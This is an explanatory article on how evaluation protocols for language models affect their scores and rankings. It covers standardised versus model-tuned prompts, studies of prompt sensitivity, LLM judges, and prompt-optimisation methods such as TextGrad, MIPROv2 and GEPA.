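# One standard prompt or a prompt tuned to each model: how test conditions affect comparisons of language models

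## What is a closed-book, single-pass test with one prompt for every model?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. Because a language model only takes in text and continues it, somebody has to decide what text to send, what the model may do before it answers, and how a program will find the answer in the output. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI-testing bodies, calls the full set of these procedures an "evaluation protocol". Two evaluators who follow different protocols can test the same model on the same questions and report quite different scores without either having made a mistake.

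A closed-book, single-pass test with a standardised prompt is the simplest protocol in wide use. Closed-book means the model answers from what it learned in training, with no search, documents or tools. Single-pass means the model receives one request and gives one reply per question, with no feedback, retry or revision. A standardised prompt is one template that the evaluator uses unchanged for every model. These choices are separate, and many published tests make one without the others.

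### One question, from template to score

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) prints a complete request from an anatomy test. The request opens with the instruction "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy." An exemplar, or solved example, follows. It has four statements, lettered A to D, about the pleura (the membrane around the lungs), with "Answer: C" underneath. The test question comes next, in the same layout. It asks for the term for the body's ability to keep its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. The request ends with the word "Answer:".

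The prompt template is everything in that request except the test question. The temperature, which controls how randomly the program chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), is set to zero, so the program always chooses the most probable token. The reply is limited to one token, which leaves room for a letter and nothing else. The scoring program gives one point if the reply is D, the letter in the answer key, and zero otherwise. The model's score is the average over all the questions.

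A one-letter answer is easy to score. Free text is harder because a program must first find the answer and then decide whether it means the same as the one in the key. The best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls the Key Problem. This difficulty is a large part of why so many benchmarks use multiple choice.

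Errors in preparing questions or extracting answers can distort scores, even on multiple-choice tests. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, ran seven open models through one shared pipeline and found that their prepared copy of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had the correct answer in position A for all 500 selected questions. A model that always replied "A" would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, the same strategy would have scored 23.8%. They also traced some of one model's apparent failures in arithmetic to replies in which the extraction program could not find a final answer.

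### What an evaluator can change

The anatomy request settles half a dozen matters at once, and each could have gone another way.

The wording is the obvious one: the instruction, the labels, the line breaks. Small changes here can move scores, sometimes by a lot.

A prompt with no exemplars is zero-shot and a prompt with several is few-shot, terms that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, did much to establish. Exemplars show the model the task and, just as usefully, the format, without retraining it. Without an exemplar, a request can be hard even for a person. The GPT-3 paper's example is "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which leaves open what the table should contain. The GPT-3 team typically used 10 to 100 exemplars and drew a new random set for each test question. Liang and colleagues used the same five throughout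 a test, reasoning that someone who really has only a few examples cannot keep drawing new ones. They then repeated each test with three different sets to see how much the choice of exemplars affected the results.

An evaluator also decides whether the model receives outside material, such as a passage that contains the answer, and whether it may reason. In direct answering, the model answers without generating any reasoning first. Alternatively, the evaluator can let it write out steps (chain-of-thought) or switch on its reasoning mode, if it has one. The terms "closed-book" and "single-pass" don't specify whether the model may reason, so evaluators have to report that separately.

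The number of attempts matters for a simple arithmetical reason. Under the usual measure, pass@1, the model gets credit only for its first answer. Under pass@k it gets credit if any of k attempts is correct. A model with an even chance of solving a problem on each independent try scores 50% at pass@1 and 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, at pass@5. (Running a test five times and averaging is something else. That is still pass@1, with less noise.)

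The last item is tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. A model uses them through a scaffold, the program that carries out the model's requests and returns the results.

The anatomy question could appear under any of these four set-ups:

| Set-up | What the model receives | What it may do | Requests per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, direct answering | Template and question | Write one letter | One |
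| Closed-book, with reasoning | Template and question, with room to work | Write out steps, then a letter | One |
| Open-book, single-pass | Template, question and a page from a physiology textbook | Write one letter | One |
| Agent with search | Question and a list of tools | Search, read, search again, then submit a letter | Usually several |

A wrong multiple-choice answer means something different under each test condition. Under direct answering, the model either never stored the fact or could not produce it at once. A model with room to reason can rule out anabolism and catabolism before it chooses, because both are kinds of metabolism. If the model is given the textbook page, the question mostly tests reading. An agent can fail by searching badly or by trusting an unreliable page.

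Current practice mixes these test conditions. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes one test of 1,000 difficult academic questions, given without tools and with a prompt that asks for an explanation as well as an answer. This test is closed-book and single-pass, and it allows reasoning. Another test supplies the full text of a long document and takes a single reply, so it is single-pass but not closed-book. A third gives an agent web search, page retrieval and code execution to complete office tasks.

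### Where closed-book testing comes from

The term "closed-book" goes back to Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer's 2020 paper *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. Until then, most question-answering systems either received a passage that contained the answer or searched for one in a large collection, as in an open-book exam. Roberts and colleagues took T5, a Google model trained largely by filling gaps in web text, and trained it further on question-and-answer pairs. They then tested it on questions without the documents that came with each dataset, so its correct answers had to come from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

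The closed-book models did better than one might expect. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% for a model with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for one with 11 billion. Extra training on sentences with names and dates blanked out raised the larger model's score to 60.5%. On WebQuestions, a set of web queries, the best closed-book model scored 42.8%, against 42.4% for the best system that could retrieve documents. On Natural Questions, retrieval scored higher, 41.5% to 35.2%.

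These scores were probably too low. The marking program accepted only answers that matched the key almost exactly, so Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers it had rejected. Twenty were correct but phrased differently ("Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" where the key had "Kate Mulgrew"), and another twenty were correct answers missing from the key. Seventeen questions had no definite answer without a date or a source. Correcting for all this raised accuracy from the mid-thirties to 57.8%. Strict marking lowers a closed-book model's score more than that of a model that can copy the expected phrase from a document.

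The 2020 test also allowed T5 to be fine-tuned on training questions from the same dataset, which today's closed-book tests mostly do not. The GPT-3 team instead left their model's parameters unchanged and gave it at most some examples in the prompt. It still scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, matching or beating the fine-tuned closed-book models of the time.

A closed-book score measures recall, which is only loosely tied to how well a model does when it can look things up. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models on the same questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Every model improved a good deal with the passage, but the relative gain was smaller for larger models, presumably because they had already memorised more. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, built a closed-book test of 2,104 questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia. Nearly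 every model has Wikipedia in its training data, so a miss more likely means that the model failed to recall the answer than that it never saw it. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.6% and 30.7% on this test, and 73.2% and 60.0% on a companion test with a search tool. The two tests use different questions, so the rise does not measure the effect of search, but someone comparing these models on closed-book scores alone would miss the 13-point gap on the search test.

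### One reply is not one forward pass

"Single-pass" is easy to confuse with "forward pass", which is one run of the input through a neural network. Each forward pass yields a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 forward passes. A single-pass test with a reasoning model may involve many thousands of them.

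It is also possible to stop after the first. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, wanted to compare Jev, a commercial model that picks among options and never writes text, with two ordinary open models. They turned off the open models' reasoning and had them generate nothing at all. Each option received a code that is a single token, such as A or B. One forward pass gave the probability p of each code as the next token, and they rescaled these to sum to one over the K options:

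P(option i) = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K)

The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. For a typical question, the two models put at least 99.7% of their probability on valid codes, so the rescaling discarded very little. HELM's anatomy request, which has a limit of one token, is nearly equivalent.

An older method gets an answer without generating text. The GPT-3 team appended the full text of each option to the question and compared how probable the model made each one, averaging per token so that long options were not penalized for their length. On a few datasets they instead computed P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:"), which corrects for options that are probable just because they are common phrases. Liang and colleagues compared scoring each option separately with showing all the options together and asking for a letter. The choice affected accuracy considerably,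 and neither method was best everywhere. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), the test software still computes the likelihood of every option for multiple-choice questions, and it generates text for the other tasks.

These methods need access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, as Biderman and colleagues note. Comparisons that include models from these services have to rely on written replies. Two tables can therefore both be labelled "zero-shot, multiple choice" when one reports answers read from a single forward pass and the other reports answers given after a page of working.

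### Why HELM gave every model the same prompt

Before HELM, published results for different models often could not be compared. Liang and colleagues found that the average model had published results on only 17.9% of their core scenarios (a scenario is roughly a task plus a kind of text). T5 and an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common in their original papers. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, some scores came from models given extra training on the task and others from models given only a prompt. Liang and colleagues raised the coverage to 96.0% by running 30 models from 12 organisations with the same five-example prompts.

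Their main argument is that the test should evaluate the language model, not a system that someone has built around it for one task. If each model had its own carefully tuned prompt, a difference in scores might come from the models or from the work put into the prompts. Using the same prompt for every model rules out the second explanation.

They also hoped that plain prompts would push developers towards models that respond well to ordinary language, without what they call "model-specific incantations", and they treated the prompt as something a user would type rather than something to optimise. This standard is sensible for a product that strangers will use, but much less so for a company that will run one model on one task for a year and has time to find the right wording.

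Liang and colleagues acknowledged that some models may suit other prompts, and that a model that does poorly in HELM may do well elsewhere. They gave five exemplars to T0++, which its developers had designed to work with none. T5 was not built to learn from exemplars or to follow instructions in a prompt. A low score in HELM could therefore mean that the model is weak or that the test doesn't suit it, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. To address this, they proposed that developers declare how their models should be evaluated.

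Evaluators still standardise tests, but less strictly than before. Manik and Wang describe their aim as "controlled comparability, not prompt optimization". Artificial Analysis promises identical conditions, and in practice it gives every model the same prompt and marks the answers the same way, but fits some settings to the model. It uses zero-shot instructions, which suit present-day chat models. It sets the temperature to 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for those with it, unless the developer recommends another value, and lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer permits.

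### Two questions an evaluation can ask

Whether that is fair depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Building on draft US guidance that NIST released for comment in January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NAAIMES says that marking should always be the same for every model. How strictly to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose, because a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Trying to find out what it could do is called elicitation.

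Model m has a score s(m, p) under protocol p. An evaluator might ask how the model performs under stated conditions, which is s(m, p₀) for a protocol p₀ that the evaluator describes in full. Another question is how well the model could perform, which is the maximum of s(m, p) over every protocol the evaluator allows. The evaluator can answer the first question directly by running the test, but not the second, because nobody can try every prompt. A search produces only the best score found so far. If that score comes from questions kept out of the search, it estimates a lower bound on how well the model could perform.

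The two questions can also have different answers. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 65% with the shared prompt, but with the best known prompt for each, A scores 72% and B scores 78%. Model A is then better for someone who will use the shared prompt, and model B is better for someone willing to tune the prompt.

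## How much do scores move when only the wording or layout of the prompt changes?

Changing only a prompt's punctuation can change a model's score a lot. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the instruction, exemplars and questions fixed and varied only the layout: colons, capital letters, line breaks, and whether options were labelled with letters or Roman numerals. One task was to identify the type of stereotype in a short passage (gender, profession, race or religion). Accuracy was 4.3% with the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% with the colons removed. Random guessing among the four types would score about 25%, so the first layout must have steered the model towards wrong answers.

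That example is close to the worst case. Sclar and colleagues took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, drew ten equivalent layouts at random for each, and measured what they call the performance spread:

spread = (best score over the layouts) − (worst score over the layouts)

Across ten prompt layouts, the median spread between the best and worst scores was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, one of Meta's open models. Ten layouts probably understate the spread, since twenty would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Larger models, more examples in the prompt and instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) did not remove the effect. In a search of 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

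### Why a fixed prompt can favour one model

These changes in score matter for comparisons because a layout that lowers one model's score may not lower another's. When one layout scored below another with one model, the same order held for a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, depending on the pair of models, compared with 50% by chance.

To see why this is a problem, split the score of model m with template p into three parts:

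s(m, p) = aₘ + bₚ + cₘₚ

Here aₘ is the model's average score over all templates, bₚ is how much the template helps or hurts models in general, and cₘₚ is the extra effect of this template on this model. If an evaluator tests models A and B with the same template, the difference between their scores is (a_A − a_B) + (c_Ap − c_Bp). The general effect b cancels, which is the point of a standardised prompt, but the model-specific effect c does not. The near-random agreement between models suggests that c is large. Giving both models the same prompt can therefore still favour one of them.

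Sclar and colleagues found that changing the prompt's layout can reverse which of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B scores higher. When one model led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points with a different layout. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. Testing more questions with a single layout would only have made an evaluator more confident in that layout's result.

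### Rewording the instruction

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording as well. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the bad rewrites by hand. This left about 240 versions per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises, and about 175 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder problems. For 14 more tasks, they used instructions that people had written after the models were trained, in case the models had seen the other instructions during training. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers.

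In one LMENTRY task, the model must write a word that does not contain a given letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger version of the same model, by 46, so neither verb is better in general.

To measure how far the instructions agreed about the order of the models, they used Kendall's W. With m instructions and n models, add up each model's ranks to get Rᵢ, and let R̄ be the average of these sums. Then

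W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when every instruction gives the same order, which puts the sums as far apart as possible, and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated, which makes the sums nearly equal. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard, so the choice of instruction affected the order a great deal on LMENTRY and less, but still noticeably, on BIG-bench Hard.

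The values of W are better evidence than the most extreme pairs of instructions, because they use all the instructions. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first under one instruction and ninth under another, but those two instructions produced the most different rankings of roughly 15,000 possible pairs. The scores are also imprecise, because each instruction was tested on at most 100 questions, and a score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points.

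Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that evaluators should test many instructions and choose a summary score that fits their purpose. A developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product can compare the models' maximum scores, checked on fresh questions. They recommend the average for describing a new model in general. They also propose a combined score, the maximum multiplied by 1 − (maximum − average), which penalises models that do well only with a lucky prompt. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b had a maximum of 0.74, tied for the highest of any model, and an average of 0.17, which gives a combined score of 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32.

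### Testing a hundred templates for the price of two

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so running 100 templates takes 1.4 million answers per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that can estimate the distribution of scores over the 100 templates from about 28,000 answers, as many as two templates would normally need. It uses only a few templates for each question and estimates the remaining results statistically.

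Suppose a subject has 200 questions and the evaluator can afford 400 answers. The program spreads them evenly, so that each template gets four questions and each question appears under two templates. Averaging four answers would be hopeless, because a template that happened to get four hard questions would look terrible. PromptEval instead estimates a difficulty βⱼ for each question and a helpfulness θᵢ for each template at the same time, using a kind of model that psychologists developed for exams (item response theory):

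P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

A template with θ = 0.5 has a 73% chance of success on a question with β = −0.5 and a 27% chance on a harder one with β = 1.5. To estimate a template's score, the program adds its real results on the four questions it was tested on to the predicted probabilities for the other 196, then divides by 200. Sorting the 100 estimates gives the distribution. The median describes a typical prompt. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could get, and the 5th as what an unskilled user might see.

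Four answers are very little evidence about a template, so the better versions of the method predict θ from the template's features, such as its colons and line breaks or a numerical summary of its text. Answers from one template then help estimate θ for similar ones. These versions estimate the median well from few answers but need more for the extremes. The formula assumes a template is equally helpful for every question, so it can't capture one that helps with some questions and hurts with others.

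Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Overall scores varied fairly little, and less than in the earlier results. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, though, most models had an average gap of around 10 points between their best and worst templates. A template that did well in one subject often did not in another, so much of the effect averaged out over the 57 subjects. A model's total MMLU score is therefore a fairly safe basis for choosing it, much safer than its score in law or chemistry. As in the earlier work, no group of templates suited all the models.

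### How much of this comes from the scoring?

In tests by Sclar and colleagues, some layouts lowered scores by producing replies that the scoring program could not use. Their median spread of 7.5 points came from comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the valid options. When they instead had the models write replies and required an exact match, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy tended to fall along with the share of replies that named a valid option.

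Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of the prompt sensitivity others had reported comes from how answers were scored. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. They first scored the answers by conventional fixed rules, comparing the options' probabilities for multiple choice and counting shared words for NarrativeQA, which asks about stories. Under the word-counting rule, "Fifty years" gets half marks if the key has "50 years". They then had the models write replies and gave Gemini 2.0 Flash each reply with the question and the correct answer, asking it only to decide whether the reply matched.

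On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the fixed rules ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which must be an error, because twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.) The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models was 0.30 under the fixed rules and 0.92 with the judge. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman's rho from 1 to 0.8, so 0.92 means less than one such swap for a typical pair of templates.

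Fixed rules can go wrong with one of the templates, which asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows the template will begin with "I", so the probability it gives to a bare "A" at that point may reveal little about which option it would choose. A judge avoids this problem by reading the whole sentence.

Two further results support this explanation. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based program already treated equivalent expressions as equal even when they were written differently, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. Good enough rules can therefore replace a judge. Hua and colleagues also tested two older models, in case newer ones had become more robust. With the judge, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.14 to 0.02.

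The table gives the results for each benchmark. The last column comes from a separate check, in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, fixed rules | Rank correlation, judge, same models | Questions with the same verdict under all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
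| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | No fixed rules available | 0.81 | 88% |

The human markers mostly agreed with the judge. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92 over all six benchmarks. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but there the markers agreed with one another barely more than they agreed with the judge.

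The argument is weakest on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The rank correlation for the four open models reached only 0.50 even with the judge. Human graders found that at least one template changed whether the answer was correct on 48% of the sampled questions, so rigid automatic scoring can't explain those changes. The likely reasons are that small models are unsure of these answers, so slight changes to the prompt alter them, and that the models' scores are close enough for small shifts to change their ranking.

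The multiple-choice comparison also changes two things at once. Switching from option probabilities to a judge changes how answers are marked, but it also means the model writes a reply and may explain itself before answering. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. It does show that much of the earlier instability came from the whole procedure of prompt, answer format and scoring, so evaluators who still compare option probabilities should expect similar instability.

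A judge also needs its own prompt. Polo and colleagues wrote 100 versions of the prompt for a judge that rates the quality of open-ended replies. The order of four models with similar abilities changed in 36% of the versions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the same problem for correctness on SQuAD v2, a reading test. With five wordings, the average Kendall's tau between rankings was only 0.18, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge. But their judge had the correct answer to compare with, and most replies were a choice among four options, so the result is less reassuring for judging essays or summaries than for that kind of marking.

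### Newer models

The prompt seems to have little effect on how present-day reasoning models score on simple question-and-answer tests. The research group Epoch AI found that four widely used software packages each present GPQA Diamond with a different template. The default temperature is 0 in one package, 0.5 in two and 1 in the other. One template includes "Let's think step by step", while another has only an instruction to give the letter of the answer. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

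Six points sounds like a lot, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. The standard error of a score of 77% is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.030

or three percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores it is √2 times that, about 4.2 points, so a gap of six is well within chance. It is even less surprising when the six points separate the highest and lowest of several scores. Epoch AI saw variation of similar size when it repeated the test with nothing changed. This is not evidence that the prompt has no effect, since a real difference of two or three points would be invisible on a test of this length.

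Differences of that size can matter when models have similar scores. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%, and that such shifts are large enough to reorder a leaderboard. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, a typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst of 15 models. Individual models still moved by up to seven places overall and up to ten on one measure, because scores in the middle of the table were so close. Strong models stayed clearly apart from weak ones whatever the prompt, so this kind of ranking is reliable at the top and bottom, but most of the order in between is not.

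Larger changes to a prompt still affect newer models in different ways. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 undergraduate essays with 27 prompts each. The prompts differed in how detailed the marking criteria were, whether they described the usual spread of marks, and how the model should go about deciding. For Gemini 3 Flash, the criteria explained 57% of the variation in accuracy between prompts. For GPT-5.4, the way of deciding explained 35% and the criteria had no significant effect. These prompts contain different information, so this goes beyond wording, and with only 27 prompts per model the percentages are rough. But the difficulty for a fixed prompt is the same as it was in 2023: an improvement chosen with one model in mind may do little for another. (Automatic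 prompt search, which looks for a good prompt for each model, is one response.)

### Stable scores and changing answers

A score can stay almost the same while many of the answers change. If a new wording turns six right answers out of 100 into wrong ones and five wrong answers into right ones, the score falls by only one point, but eleven results have changed. Gemma-2's judged score on ARC-Challenge hardly moved, for example, but 14% of the sampled questions had a different result under at least one template. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore counts gains and losses separately, using rewordings that leave the correct answer unchanged.

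Which measure is appropriate depends on whether someone cares about the score, the ranking or the individual answers:

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Best score minus worst score | The typical prompt; it also grows as one tries more templates |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance of the scores from their average | Gains and losses that cancel |
| Quantiles | The score that a given share of templates falls below | Prompts unlike those in the sample |
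| Rank correlation or Kendall's W | Agreement between the orders of the models | The size of the gaps between models |
| Gains and losses | Shares of questions that become right or wrong | Changes that would also occur if one repeated the same prompt |
| Answer consistency | Share of prompts that give the most common answer | Whether that answer is right |

Answer consistency is a useful measure for questions that have no right answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of factual questions with three surveys of political and social values, using models from four open families. Average consistency was 0.849 on the factual questions and 0.787 on the surveys. Consistency was almost equal on the two when words were swapped for near-synonyms (0.938 and 0.933), but when the layout changed it was lower on the surveys (0.743) than on the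 factual questions (0.873). A changed answer also does more damage in a survey, because it changes the opinion a researcher would attribute to the model.

Consistency was by far the lowest when the order of the options changed, at 0.485 on factual questions and 0.328 on surveys. These figures are hard to interpret because Kamal and colleagues don't make clear whether they translated reordered options back to the original letters, as they did with substituted labels such as numbers. If they compared only the letters, a model that chose the same answer after it moved from A to C would count as inconsistent.

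*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) sets the strictest standard. Its test has 136 families of four closely related questions. All the questions are easy for people, and many include an image. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on four tries at each of the four questions in a family, or sixteen correct answers in all.

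Scores fall partly because small error rates add up over sixteen tries. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen right in 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong repeatedly. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries of exactly the same prompt.

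The fall from 97% to 86% doesn't measure sensitivity to wording, because the questions change too. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture, and the correct answer may be different. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and made few errors on the other three, which suggests this variant was harder. The test's makers also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the error rates are higher than they would be on everyday requests.

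Ranking the 18 models by how often they answer correctly on all sixteen tries, rather than by single-try accuracy, swaps only two neighbouring pairs. The gaps between models change far more. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen tries had to be correct.

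## How is a prompt or context tuned to one model, and how can the tuning mislead?

Because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another, an evaluator can search for a good prompt for each model separately. A prompt has three parts: instructions I, exemplars E and the test question x. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, describe the search as finding the instructions and exemplars that give model M the highest average score on a set V of validation questions:

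(I*, E*) = arg max (1/|V|) Σ J(y, M(I + E + x))

Here "arg max" means the I and E that make the rest of the line as large as possible. M(I + E + x) is the model's reply, y is the correct answer, and J is the marking rule. The evaluator then runs the winning prompt once on a separate held-out set T and reports the average score there:

Score(M) = (1/|T|) Σ J(y, M(I* + E* + x))

Most methods also need a third set of questions for training. The optimiser (the program that runs the search) may read the training questions and copy from them. It uses the validation questions only to compare candidate prompts, and it has no access to the held-out questions.

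Nobody can try every possible prompt. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* that developers usually have few labelled examples and can run only a few trials. Some systems use several prompts in a row, such as one to write a search query and another to answer from the results. Only the final answer is scored, so developers can't tell from the score which prompt caused a failure. Each method below looks for a few dozen promising prompts to try.

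### TextGrad: one model criticises another's prompt

Training a neural network relies on gradients, numbers that indicate how to change each parameter. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with written criticism. The model under test answers a few training questions with the current prompt. A critic model reads the prompt, the replies and the marks, and explains how the prompt should change. A model then rewrites the prompt accordingly, and the program keeps the new version only if it scores higher on the validation questions.

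In the main experiments, GPT-4o criticised prompts for GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. One task was to count the objects of a given type in a list. The starting prompt told GPT-3.5 to think step by step and gave a format for the answer. After 12 rounds of this search, the prompt told it to list each item with its quantity, add the quantities, check that each item was relevant and double-check the total. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.1% after the search added advice to restate the problem and verify each step. A person could have written either of the tuned prompts, but the search showed which advice helped GPT-3.5.

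TextGrad needs questions with known answers, and it returns a new instruction without exemplars. The 12 rounds used only 36 training questions, three at a time, but checking the 12 rewrites on the 100 validation questions for object counting took about 1,200 answers. Sadjoli and colleagues allowed 24 rewrites and checked each on up to 100 questions, which took as many as 2,400 answers per model and task.

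The gain from tuning is harder to interpret when the critic is a strong model. If GPT-4o, as the critic, adds a good method for the task to GPT-3.5's prompt, the tuned score reflects some of GPT-4o's ability as well as GPT-3.5's.

### Bootstrapped search: the model writes its own exemplars

A good exemplar for a reasoning task includes a worked solution, but many datasets contain only the final answers. Bootstrapped few-shot search therefore has the model produce the solutions. It runs the model on training questions and keeps the full working whenever the final answer is right. It then draws random sets of these solved questions, tries each set in the prompt, and selects the one that scores best on validation questions.

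Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, used this method with at most three exemplars in a prompt and 16 trials. They mostly capped validation at 100 questions. At that cap, a search required up to 1,600 answers, plus those needed to create the exemplars. The method returns the original instruction with the winning exemplars added.

The method needs final answers but no written solutions, which makes it easy to apply. But it can't check the working, so if a model makes two mistakes that cancel out, the program will accept the solution and may show it to the model as an example to follow.

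Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this search, with eight exemplars, against TextGrad. The two tied at 81.1% on GSM8K, and TextGrad scored higher on object counting, 91.9% to 84.9%. Combining TextGrad's instruction with the bootstrapped exemplars gave 82.1% on GSM8K, only one percentage point better than either alone. Exemplars also make every later request longer and more expensive.

### MIPROv2: searching over instructions and exemplars together

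MIPROv2 is a version of MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced. It first bootstraps several sets of exemplars. A "proposer" model then writes a list of possible instructions, using a summary of the dataset, a description of the program and some successful solutions. Finally, MIPROv2 looks for the best pairing of an instruction with a set of exemplars.

With 18 instructions and 18 sets of exemplars, one prompt has 324 possible pairings, and a system with two prompts has 324², or about 105,000. MIPROv2 therefore uses Bayesian search, which predicts from past trials which choices are worth trying next. It divides those trials into better and worse ones, and favours instructions and exemplars that appear more often among the better ones. It scores most pairings on a small random batch of questions. Periodically, it runs the pairing with the best average on the full set, and at the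 end it returns the pairing with the highest score on the full set.

MIPROv2 tuned a prompt for HotpotQA, a test whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The original prompt was one line telling the model to turn a question and a summary of the first search into a new search query. MIPROv2 added an instruction to reason about what was missing, along with worked examples. In one example, the question asks which league a footballer's team plays in. The first search has found the team but not the league, so the model searches for the team's league.

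MIPROv2's Bayesian search can only choose from the instructions on the list, so it cannot add useful advice that all of them omit.

### GEPA: learning from failures

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present a method that keeps writing new instructions as it learns what goes wrong. It starts with a pool that contains only the original prompt and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
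2. Run it on three training questions. Collect the replies, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of documents that a search missed.
3. Give all of this to a model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three questions, and discard it unless it scores higher than the old one.
5. If it does, score it on every validation question and add it to the pool.

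When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation questions.

Three questions are too few to filter prompts reliably. If the old and new prompts both have 70% accuracy and their errors are independent, the new one will still score higher about a third of the time. Step 5 is the main check and uses most of the budget.

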